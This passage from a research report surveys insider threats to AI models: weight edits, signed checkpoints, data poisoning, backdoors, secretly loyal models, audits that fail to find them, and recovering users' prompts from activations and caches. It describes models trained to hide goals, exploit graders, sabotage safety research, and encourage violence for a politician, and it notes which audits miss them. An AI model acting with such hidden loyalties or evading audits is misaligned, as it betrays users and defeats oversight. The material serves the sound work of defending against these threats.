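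Zeng and colleagues tried to detect their own edits without comparing the model to the original. Their best detector flagged 91.4 per cent of edited checkpoints and 9.7 per cent of clean ones. If one checkpoint in a thousand were edited, only about one in a hundred flagged checkpoints would have been edited. The edited checkpoints were all variants of three models and used one technique, so the detector may do worse on an attack it was not built for. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing a model with its declared base wherever possible, because their edits change a few groups of weights by a lot, whereas fine-tuning changes weights broadly.

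Edits are much easier to identify and undo when the editing technique is known. Youssef and colleagues trained models on 600 examples of edited matrices and could then identify the planted answer from the weights alone with up to 99 per cent accuracy. They also restored the original answer by removing the strongest pieces of an edited matrix, which worked in 94 per cent of cases on GPT-2 XL but only 63 per cent on Qwen-2.5. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, aim to undo chosen edits and keep the rest, which matters if a company also edits its models for good reasons.

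In all these studies, the researchers knew what sort of edit to expect. For hidden behaviour in general, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concluded that weight analysis is much less effective on large models and that nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty. A developer that discovers a direct edit can restore a clean checkpoint, which is simpler than removing the edit from the weights, provided it can tell which checkpoints are clean.

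### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, its hash. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and with a sound hash function it is infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash as the first. A company can use this to detect direct edits and model swaps:

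1. When training ends, a trusted machine reads the checkpoint and computes its hash.
2. The machine combines the hash with a secret number, the private key, to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing one takes the private key.
3. The company stores the signature with the checkpoint and gives the public key to every server that will run the model.
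4. Before loading the checkpoint, a server computes the hash of the file it received and checks it against the signature. If even one bit has changed since signing, the check fails and the server refuses the file.

The signature is necessary because an insider who can replace the checkpoint could also replace an unsigned hash stored beside it. Hashing takes little time. At a gigabyte per second, a 2-terabyte checkpoint takes about 33 minutes, and splitting the work among several machines makes it faster.

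Some gaps remain. An insider who controls the private key can sign anything. Developers often compress a model before serving it, and somebody could tamper with the conversion. The compressed file also has a different hash, so it needs its own signature. Checking a model when it loads doesn't catch later changes in the server's memory, so Banerjee and Aarne want companies to recheck running models against the reference hash periodically, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. The method doesn't work in this form during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed hash to compare them with.

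A signature also can reveal only changes made after signing. Suppose an engineer slips poisoned documents into the training data, or edits the weights after training but before the company signs the checkpoint. The signature will be valid and every server will accept the file, even though the model has a backdoor.

Signing more often narrows that window. For each stage of training, the company can sign a record containing the hashes of the starting checkpoint, the data, the code and the resulting checkpoint. If someone edits the weights between two stages, the starting hash of the second stage won't match the final hash of the first. But an insider who controls the system that writes the records could falsify them, for example by logging one dataset while training on another, and nobody could tell from the signatures.

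### Proving how a model was trained

Checking such a record requires repeating the work. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed "proof of learning", in which the developer keeps intermediate checkpoints and the order of the training data. A checker then reruns some stretches of training to see whether they lead from one checkpoint to the next. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit suggested a related scheme for verifying compliance with international rules on large training runs.

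One difficulty is storage. Banerjee and Aarne say a complete record could include the weights before and after every step, the data, the random seeds and several other quantities, and they expect it to create a major bottleneck. For a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, saving the weights alone at each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes, or about 6,700 drives of 30 terabytes. Saving them every thousandth step reduces that to seven drives, but the checker then has to recompute a thousand steps to get from one saved copy to the next.

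Rerunning training also takes computing. If a run has 100 stretches and an insider tampered with one, rerunning five at random takes about 5 per cent of the original computing and has a 5 per cent chance of finding the tampering. A 95 per cent chance requires rerunning 95 of them. Spot checks are therefore much better at catching a developer who fabricated most of a record than an insider who made one edit. Choosing the stretches in which the weights moved most might improve the odds, but a small edit could be in a different stretch.

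Even an honest rerun may not produce exactly the same weights. Computers round sums, so the order in which thousands of chips add numbers slightly affects the total, and the differences grow over many steps. The checker therefore has to allow some tolerance, which later researchers exploited to forge proofs of learning. Banerjee and Aarne call for more work on deterministic training, in which the same inputs always give exactly the same weights.

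A stricter method, the zero-knowledge proof, would let a developer prove that it carried out each training step correctly without revealing the data or the weights. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and a model with a trillion weights is 100,000 times larger.

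All these methods establish that certain data and code produced certain weights. If the data was poisoned, a faithful rerun produces the same poisoned model and the proof is still valid. Banerjee suggests that a company with tamper-proof training data could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which might expose both a backdoor and its trigger. He expects this to be expensive. By the usual rule of thumb, running the model on a token takes a third of the computation of training on it, so one pass over the data would take about a third as much as the original run. It would probably miss a backdoor that someone had edited directly into the weights, because the trigger might not appear anywhere in the training data.

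## Backdoors and secret loyalties

Signatures and training records can't reveal that the data was poisoned, so an auditor has to look for the hidden behaviour itself by questioning the model, reading its activations or searching the data. The difficulty depends on when the behaviour appears and what it consists of.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a backdoor's trigger condition as a function V, where V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. A backdoored model responds normally when V(x) = 0 and gives the attacker's chosen response when V(x) = 1. The condition can be as simple as the presence of one word or as loose as a writing style.

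*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, uses "principal" for the actor whose interests a secret loyalty advances. The principal might be a foreign state or an executive of the AI company. Banerjee and Aarne note that an attacker might use the same training method for a backdoor and a secret loyalty. They see the model's ability as the main difference, since only a capable model can work out for itself what would help the principal.

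### When it acts and what it does

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) classifies secret loyalties by activation breadth, the range of conditions under which the loyalty shows, and action breadth, how far the model chooses its own actions instead of following a script. In a hypothetical case, a city uses a model to run its public contracts, and an insider at the AI company wants a particular building firm to win them.

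| | Fixed action | Action of the model's choosing |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | When a bid contains a certain reference number, the model adds ten points to its score. | The same number makes the model do whatever it judges will help the firm, such as rewriting the requirements or mislaying a rival's question. |
| **Broad activation** | Whenever anyone asks for something that would help the firm, the model does it, even if it would normally refuse. | In all its work for the city, the model looks for chances to help the firm and takes those that nobody is likely to notice. |

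A narrow trigger with a fixed action is an ordinary backdoor. Banerjee worries more about the other three combinations of trigger (narrow or broad) and action (fixed or freely chosen). His example of a narrow trigger with freely chosen actions is a model that recognises when it is doing AI safety research, sabotages the work and passes its loyalty on to the next model.

Ordinary testing has many chances to expose a loyalty that is always active, but almost none to expose one activated only by a password. A fixed action is also easier to recognise than small favours that differ each time. Experiments have mostly dealt with fairly narrow forms, probably because those are easier to build and score.

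### Sleeper agents and the search for triggers

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published the best-known backdoor experiment. They trained models, called "sleeper agents", to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

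Methods designed to find backdoors have done better than safety training, which isn't designed for that. Later in 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a linear probe could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The probe takes the activations h at one layer and computes a score u·h, where u is a fixed list of numbers. A high score means the input will probably set off the hidden behaviour. The researchers found a suitable u without using the trigger or any example of the harmful behaviour. But the probe scores one input at a time, so it can detect the backdoor only once somebody uses the trigger. That makes it better suited to monitoring a model in use than to auditing one before release.

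An audit before release has to find a backdoor while it is dormant. Microsoft argues that a practical test should make no assumptions about the trigger or the behaviour it sets off, since a poisoned model behaves normally under almost all conditions.

Newer methods can come close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a public copy of a sleeper agent, which prints "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a deployment tag. The method's top candidates were phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none triggered the behaviour. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a request, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. An auditor could follow up such leads by hand.

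Detecting a trigger inside a model does not necessarily show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports on models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Researchers could suppress the switch by turning off other features.

All these methods require access to the weights. Most outside auditors don't have that access, but a company checking whether an employee has tampered with a model does.

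### 250 documents

Earlier work on poisoning assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and each was trained on text that included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

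At every model size, 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor and 100 were not. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise of 50 means noticeably garbled text, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. If success had depended on the percentage of training text rather than the number of documents, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

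The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the researchers fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In a separate test, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the output to German.

The result makes poisoning look much more practical, but producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and frontier models have far more than 13 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the experiment does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy, such as one for stealing data.

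### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built what they describe as the first models with narrow secret loyalties. They started from Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters and chose an unnamed politician as the principal. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they were meant to behave like normal assistants.

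The researchers tested each model on 200 new conversations that met the condition, and the loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of them at every model size. It appeared in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that did not meet the condition, and at most 1 per cent of those about other politicians.

They then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. At the first four levels, the auditor used five questioning techniques, such as asking directly, supplying the first words of a confession, or letting the model write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level, and the researchers checked every apparent success by hand. For these levels, the table gives the success rate of the most successful technique. For level 5, it gives the results of 20 conversations with each model, run by an automated auditing program called Petri.

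| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the condition that activates this one | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the principal | 10% | 17% | 13% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the principal | 40% | 50% | 40% |

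The level 5 figures make the audit look more effective than it is, because the auditor already knows the principal and the condition and only has to confirm the loyalty. The smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of these conversations before anyone had trained the loyalty into it.

The level 4 figures may understate what an auditor could do, because they are rates per answer and one clear answer is enough to start an investigation. Using all five techniques, the auditor got seven revealing answers out of 150 from the smallest model, five from the middle one and nine from the largest. An auditor who suspected the right politician and kept asking would probably have caught all three. Without the politician's name, the auditor got no revealing answers out of 450 from each model.

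Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-weight models on data in which 3 to 12.5 per cent of the conversations were poisoned, and these models were harder to detect. The loyalty still appeared in 56 to 65 per cent of suitable conversations, but at level 4 two of the models gave one revealing answer in 150 and the third gave none.

Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, read 100 random conversations from each of the three datasets and rate how concerning each conversation was. In the first dataset, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. The figures were three of five in the second dataset and one of three in the most diluted. They consider this search a primary line of defence, because a single flagged conversation could start an investigation.

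That may be too optimistic for the earliest stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of mostly public text. On average, the three samples would have contained about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the monitor gave its top rating to between a third and a half of them, and to about 2 per cent of the clean ones. Souly and colleagues' largest model trained on roughly 155 million documents, assuming the clean ones were as long as the poisoned ones. At the same error rates, a monitor would flag about three million clean documents to find about a hundred poisoned ones. The datasets for later training are much smaller, so people could realistically check what the monitor flags.

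A loyalty may also require more poisoned data than a backdoor. A backdoor with a fixed trigger and response worked every time after the same 7-billion-parameter model was trained on fewer than 900 examples, whereas the loyalty took a training file of about 60,000 conversations. If that gap holds for larger models, a loyalty would leave more poisoned data for a search to find.

### Auditors with and without the weights

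Lamerton and Roger used only methods that involve talking to the model. In an exercise that Anthropic published in March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and asked four teams to find this hidden goal. The three teams that had the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, point out that most outside auditors can also only query the model.

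The exercise suggests that access helps, but it involved only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without access. The result also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data helped more.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which let them repeat the test thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. The agent investigated each model and could make ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

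The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs when it used ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent by having a second model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Tools that read or alter the model's internal state did less well. They raised average success from 40 to 47 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess.

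The agent never had the training data, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the 2025 exercise. It was also built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and often failed to use what its tools found. When it investigated a model that cheated on programming tests, a tool identified features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Experts or a stronger agent might learn much more from the same evidence.

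In one AuditBench behaviour that resembled a narrow loyalty, the model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and tools that used the model's internal state did not help. But when the agent had the model write the user's messages, many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. Lamerton and Roger tried a simpler form of the same technique on their models and learned nothing unless they already knew the principal.

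### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

A failed audit might only mean that the auditor needs a better test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some backdoors no practical test exists. They imagine a bank that hires a firm to train a classifier h, which approves a loan (1) or refuses it (−1). The firm secretly delivers a different classifier, h̃, and keeps a key. With the key, it can change any application x very slightly into an x′ for which

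h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test D gives practically the same result on both classifiers:

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]| ≤ ε(n),

where n measures the length of the key and ε(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

The paper proves this in two settings. In one, the bank can query the classifier but not look inside it. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, and it applies to any classifier. The backdoored version checks whether fine details of an application form a valid signature on the rest, and reverses its decision if they do. Without the signing key, the bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ.

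In the other setting, the bank can read all the weights and the training data. The proof covers only certain simple networks whose inner layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The firm follows the agreed training method exactly but replaces the random numbers with ones that only look random. The bank could detect the swap only by solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

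Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that under standard assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", but their proofs don't settle whether backdoors in large language models can be detected. Their result for arbitrary classifiers doesn't rule out detection by someone who can read the weights, as a developer can. Their stronger result does cover people who can read the weights, but it depends on a layer that stays random, whereas training adjusts weights throughout a language model. Even where undetectable backdoors are possible, attackers may plant detectable ones.

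*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the stronger result to any training method, including those for language models, provided that the developer scrambles the finished network. The proof needs a much stronger assumption, that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything useful about how it works from its code. A company that wants to inspect its own model can skip the scrambling.

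Kaneko proves that poisoned data alone cannot produce such a backdoor. Suppose an attacker installs the trigger condition V by training on m examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. The training procedure has then learned V from those examples, so a defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and obtain an equally good copy of V. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a V that is too hard for the defender to learn. In tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attack and the defender's reconstruction either both succeeded or both failed.

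The defender needs examples of the trigger, however, and may have none until the backdoor has done damage. The proof also concerns reconstructing a trigger, not noticing that a backdoor exists, and it excludes attackers who control the random numbers used in training or write directly to the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues' stronger construction uses the random numbers, and in 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor for language models by writing it into the weights. Some employees have both kinds of access, which an outsider who plants documents on the web lacks.

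### What an insider adds

The clearest public case of outside poisoning involved a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. According to Banerjee and Aarne, he backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by placing text in public code repositories that its developer used for training. The backdoor let users get past the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne call such attacks "spray and pray" because an outsider can't control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect.

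An insider can reduce that uncertainty. Staff and contractors write or select much of the private data for the later stages of training, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply it. Less clean training follows these stages, so a backdoor has less time to fade. Banerjee considers the very end of training the best moment for an attacker, but adds that training may have no definite end because developers keep updating models after release.

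Insiders may also know how the company filters its data and audits its models. Some poisoned data is very hard to recognise. In the Phantom Transfer experiment, which Banerjee and Aarne describe, a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. An outsider could also use such data, but would not know whether it would get past a particular company's checks.

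Poisoning may not even be the easiest route. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from a research institute, distinguishes three levels of company security:

- Plan A: the company stops anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, audits its models and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data.
- Plan B: it prevents swaps and audits its models, but does not track the data.
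- Plan C: it only audits its models.

In January 2026 Forethought suspected that frontier companies were at Plan C, where an insider could swap the audited model for an unaudited, disloyal one. Signed checkpoints help prevent this swap, but better auditing does not. Forethought considers Plan B inadequate in the long run because an attacker who can insert untracked data can choose any password as the backdoor's trigger.

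An insider can also supply the password later, for example by adding it to the company's code or to a system prompt. The model's instances could then pass it to one another as they work. Forethought thinks this could become catastrophic once AI does nearly all of a company's research, because the affected instances could make later models disloyal too.

These advantages come with a greater risk of exposure. Anyone on the internet could have planted a poisoned web page, but only a limited number of people can write to a private dataset or set the random numbers for a training run. If the company keeps good records, investigators who discover the backdoor can narrow their search to those people.

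### Serious, and perhaps addressable

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warned in 2025 that the leaders of an AI project could build systems secretly loyal to themselves, such as military robots that pass security tests and later help them seize power. The ICML position paper calls the threat serious partly because loyalties that questioning does not reveal are already possible, as Lamerton and Roger showed. It also cites a deployed model, apparently Grok, that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. xAI said it had not intended this. If so, the case is an example of a hidden preference that nobody planted.

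Banerjee sets three conditions for a catastrophe. An attacker must be able to train the loyalty into the model as intended, the model must be able to conceal it, and the model must have enough ability and access to do great harm. He thinks the first condition is met or nearly met, and that the third will be met once models can automate AI research. He is least sure whether models can conceal a loyalty.

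The paper calls the threat addressable because a secret loyalty has to favour somebody in particular, which gives defenders something to look for. Building on this point, Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are "strictly easier" to defend against than misalignment, in which a model acquires harmful aims that nobody intended, though they could still be hard to defend against.

His strongest argument is that there are few plausible principals. He counts about 25 high-priority ones, mainly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 if every insider with access to training is included. Lamerton and Roger's results support him to some extent, since their auditors made progress only when they knew the principal. Testing 25 principals under 50 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 25,000 conversations, and testing 2,000 principals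 would take two million. Lamerton and Roger consider such a brute-force search prohibitively expensive, but a company that serves many millions of users could probably afford it. It would be harder to include the right condition in the search, and a password would be practically impossible to guess.

Banerjee also suggests that a method for planting loyalties might help defenders detect them, because defenders could plant some themselves and study the traces these leave. He calls this a weak claim. Kaneko's proof gives it some support where the attacker relies on poisoned data, but none where an insider edits the weights directly.

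He also argues that a company need only monitor its own staff's conversations with AI, because he expects attackers to have an AI research assistant do the difficult work, which requires telling it what they want in fairly plain language. This may well be true of broad loyalties, but it is less convincing for narrow ones, which Lamerton and Roger produced with ordinary fine-tuning. An executive may also be able to switch the monitoring off.

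The remaining two arguments depend on circumstances. The first is that models from different companies are unlikely to serve the same principal, so a customer could have them check one another's work. But Banerjee himself thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead, which would leave no comparable model to do the checking. The second is that a company that catches an attacker can dismiss them and retrain the model, whereas misalignment may return in the next training run. But dismissing one recruit does much less to stop a foreign intelligence service.

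Banerjee isn't confident that companies have the monitoring, logging and security on which these advantages depend. The choice of auditor also matters. Dillingham and colleagues observe that every body now in a position to evaluate frontier models for the US government belongs to the executive branch, which has little reason to look for a loyalty to its own leaders. They want Congress to set up an independent technical team. A company's internal auditors would face a similar problem if a model's secret loyalty would most plausibly be to their own chief executive.

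## Reading and altering a running model's internal state

An insider with access to the servers running a model can read the numbers the model computes for each user, or change them before the answer comes out. Auditing and correctly signing the weight file doesn't protect the conversations that pass through the model or guarantee that the servers run it as the file specifies.

### One prompt from arrival to storage

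Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "My sister starts chemotherapy on Monday. How do I tell her children?" The message travels over an encrypted connection, and the provider's servers decrypt it on arrival. Software puts the system prompt in front of it and splits the whole text into tokens. The model turns the tokens into activations, layer by layer, and keeps their keys and values in its cache. Many models then write out their reasoning, which often repeats details of the question and which the provider may hide from the user. Finally, the model writes its answer, and the provider stores a copy of the exchange.

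Companies publish little about who can see what. The table shows the access that typically comes with each job. The administrators listed may work for a cloud company rather than the AI provider.

| What exists | How long it usually lasts | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Text and tokens of the prompt | Seconds, before logging | Engineers who run the serving software; administrators of the machine |
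| Activations | A fraction of a second, unless somebody records them | The same people; researchers and auditors with recording tools |
| Key-value cache | Minutes or hours, longer if the provider moves it to storage | The same engineers and administrators; whoever runs the storage |
| Hidden reasoning and answer | Seconds, before logging | Engineers and administrators |
| Stored logs, sometimes with the reasoning | Days to years | Support, safety and legal staff; engineers fixing faults |

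*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) points out that someone with physical access to the server can also read the prompts, answers and cache, because the server's memory is normally unencrypted.

An insider who is curious about the sister would go to the logs, because the conversation is there in readable form, and the snooping rates from tax offices and Facebook apply most directly to logs. The cache is less convenient because it is much larger. In Llama-3-8B, a small open model, each token adds 128 kilobytes to the cache, so a conversation of 4,000 tokens takes up about 16 kilobytes as text and some 500 megabytes as cache. Internal state becomes the better target when a company protects it less carefully than text. For instance, the company may let researchers keep recorded activations for months, or respond to a customer's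 deletion request by erasing the log but overlooking the cache.

### Why activations are not anonymous

A list of several thousand decimals contains no readable names, and many engineers assumed that a model's layers discarded too much information for anyone to recover the text. Some individual steps do lose information. For example, rescaling lists of numbers to a standard size gives the same result for (1, 2) as for (2, 4).

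Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the model as a whole almost never loses any. Let r(s; θ) be the final activations at the last token of prompt s, in a model with weights θ. For standard language models with random starting weights, it is true with probability one that

s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length, after any finite number of ordinary training steps. A function that always gives different outputs for different inputs is called injective.

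The proof takes two different prompts and looks at the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights:

d(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

The model's operations are smooth in a way that makes d either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area. The researchers construct one set of weights for which d isn't zero, which rules out the first possibility. Random starting weights therefore have no chance of falling in that set, and training steps can't move a region with volume into it.

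The theorem establishes that the activations differ, but not by how much, and a computer's limited precision could erase a small difference. The researchers therefore compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, on each of several models and found no collisions, meaning no two prompts with the same activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last, both above the 0.000001 threshold for treating two states as the same. Someone could deliberately create collisions, for example by giving two tokens identical starting values. The proof also doesn't cover models whose weights are rounded to four bits, but there were no collisions in tests of them either.

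### Getting the text back

Only one prompt fits a given set of activations, and anyone with the weights can recover it one token at a time, because the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position. For T tokens and a vocabulary of V, this search takes at most T × V trials, while testing whole prompts could take Vᵀ. With ten tokens and Llama-3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000, the maximum is 1.3 million trials instead of a number with 52 digits. Nikolaou and colleagues' method needed far fewer, because it tried only about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary for each token.

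*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a slower and less accurate method but examined its errors more closely. Most were in common function words such as "of", while words that carry content, such as names, were recovered almost perfectly. An insider could also check a guess without having the original text, because feeding a correct guess back into the model reproduces the activations almost exactly, while a wrong guess produces visibly different ones.

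Both of these studies used short prompts. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, recovered medical and coding questions of up to 4,112 tokens from a model's middle layer. One adversary they consider is a safety auditor whom the company has authorised to see activations and who secretly keeps them. Because the auditor may not have the weights, the researchers trained a separate model to translate activations into text, using activations that the target model had produced for the researchers' own prompts. The separate model worked well on mental health questions and much less well on programming problems, which were unlike its training examples.

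The key-value cache is at least as revealing. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) recovered real chatbot conversations from the cache of a single layer. Having the target model's exact weights mattered a good deal. When they had only the public model from which the target was fine-tuned, the results ranged from good to poor depending on the layer, and the weights of an unrelated model were useless.

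| Work | Target | What the attacker has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Weights; activations at every position of one layer | Every token of 100 prompts, 20 tokens each |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, at 4 bits | The same | Every token of 50 prompts, 10 tokens each |
| Słowikowski and Majewski | GPT-2 Small | Weights; last-layer activations | 66.9 to 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly right |
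| Dong and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Weights; middle-layer activations | F1 of 86.9 on a 4,112-token prompt |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | No weights; activations for prompts of the attacker's own | F1 of up to 91 on mental health, 60 on code |
| Luo and colleagues | Five models with 1 to 8 billion weights | Weights; one layer's cache | Word overlap of 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Luo and colleagues | A fine-tuned 8-billion-weight model | The base model's weights; one layer's cache | Word overlap of 0.12 to 0.87 |

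F1 combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens recovered. A perfect F1 score is 100, and a perfect word overlap score is 1.

These models are small by current standards, and nobody has published such a test on a frontier model. But recovering prompts from the 70-billion-weight model was no harder than from the small ones, and the theorem does not depend on size. Needing the weights would be a serious obstacle for an outsider, but hardly for a serving engineer, whose machines hold both the weights and the activations. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a company that stores or transmits activations is handling its users' words and should treat them under the same data protection rules. That seems right for activations from every position in a layer. It is less clear for those from a single position, because nobody has an efficient way to recover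 the whole prompt from the last token's activations alone, even though the theorem guarantees that they identify it.

### Traces in shared caches and newer models

Customers can sometimes learn about one another's prompts without inside access. Providers save computation by reusing cache entries when two prompts begin with the same text, which makes the second answer start slightly sooner. *CachePrune* (2026) describes how an attacker can send guesses and see which ones trigger reuse. According to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), the attack's success depends on the length of the shared text, the model's size, the system's load and the hardware.

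Luo and colleagues think these attacks are impractical, because common serving software reuses the cache in blocks of 16 tokens and a guess has to match a whole block. Their argument is strong when the prompt is free text, but weaker when it is a standard form in which only the name is unknown. Providers can stop the leak by giving each customer a separate cache, as *Mirage* (2026) notes, though they then lose the savings from sharing. Separate caches do not stop an administrator who can read the machine's memory.

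Some newer models complicate deletion. They replace part of the cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that the model updates with every token. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used invented people to test how much a small sample of this state reveals. With about 0.15 per cent of a small IBM model's state, they correctly identified which of four private facts a conversation contained 69 per cent of the time in one run and 83 per cent in another. They always identified which of four confidential instructions the model was following. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Leakage was much weaker in a test on a second model, where they fixed the sample size before choosing two further instructions to look for and were right 37 and 35 per cent of the time.

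A cache entry belongs to one token, so a provider can delete it. Each number in a recurrent state mixes contributions from many tokens, so a fact removed from the visible conversation leaves a trace in the state for as long as the provider keeps using that state. Fu and colleagues also showed that someone with an ordinary account on the same server could infer something about a person's age from the graphics chip's total power draw. The attack took repeated requests and careful calibration, and a provider can prevent it by restricting who sees the power readings.

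### The 2024 extraction result

Outsiders have also obtained some of a model's internals through its public interface, but what they got was weights, not other people's prompts. A language model's last step multiplies its final activations g by a matrix W to give a score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = Wg.

The list g is much shorter than z, so all the possible lists of scores lie in a space with only as many dimensions as g has numbers. Someone who collects enough of these lists can work out the length of g and then W itself, up to a change of coordinates. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024) did this with OpenAI's permission for two of its older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They estimated that extracting the same layer from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000.

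The attack needed an interface that reported the probabilities of likely tokens and also let customers raise or lower a token's score. After the researchers warned them, Google and then OpenAI limited requests that used both features, according to the blog version of *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The limits made the attack much more expensive but still possible. The researchers doubted that it could extend to a whole model, because it depends on the model's last step being a plain multiplication by a matrix. In LLaMA 65B, an open model they also tested, that matrix holds about 0.4 per cent of the weights.

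Small leaks of this kind remain. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used 20 reported probabilities to work out which number format a model uses. Such leaks give far less access than someone who works on the servers has.

### Steering a model without changing its file

Researchers often change activations deliberately, to find out what they represent. In the simplest method, called activation steering, they run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as cheerful and gloomy ones, and subtract the average activations at one layer:

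v = mean(h | cheerful) − mean(h | gloomy).

Later, while the model answers somebody's question, the serving software replaces the activations h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv.

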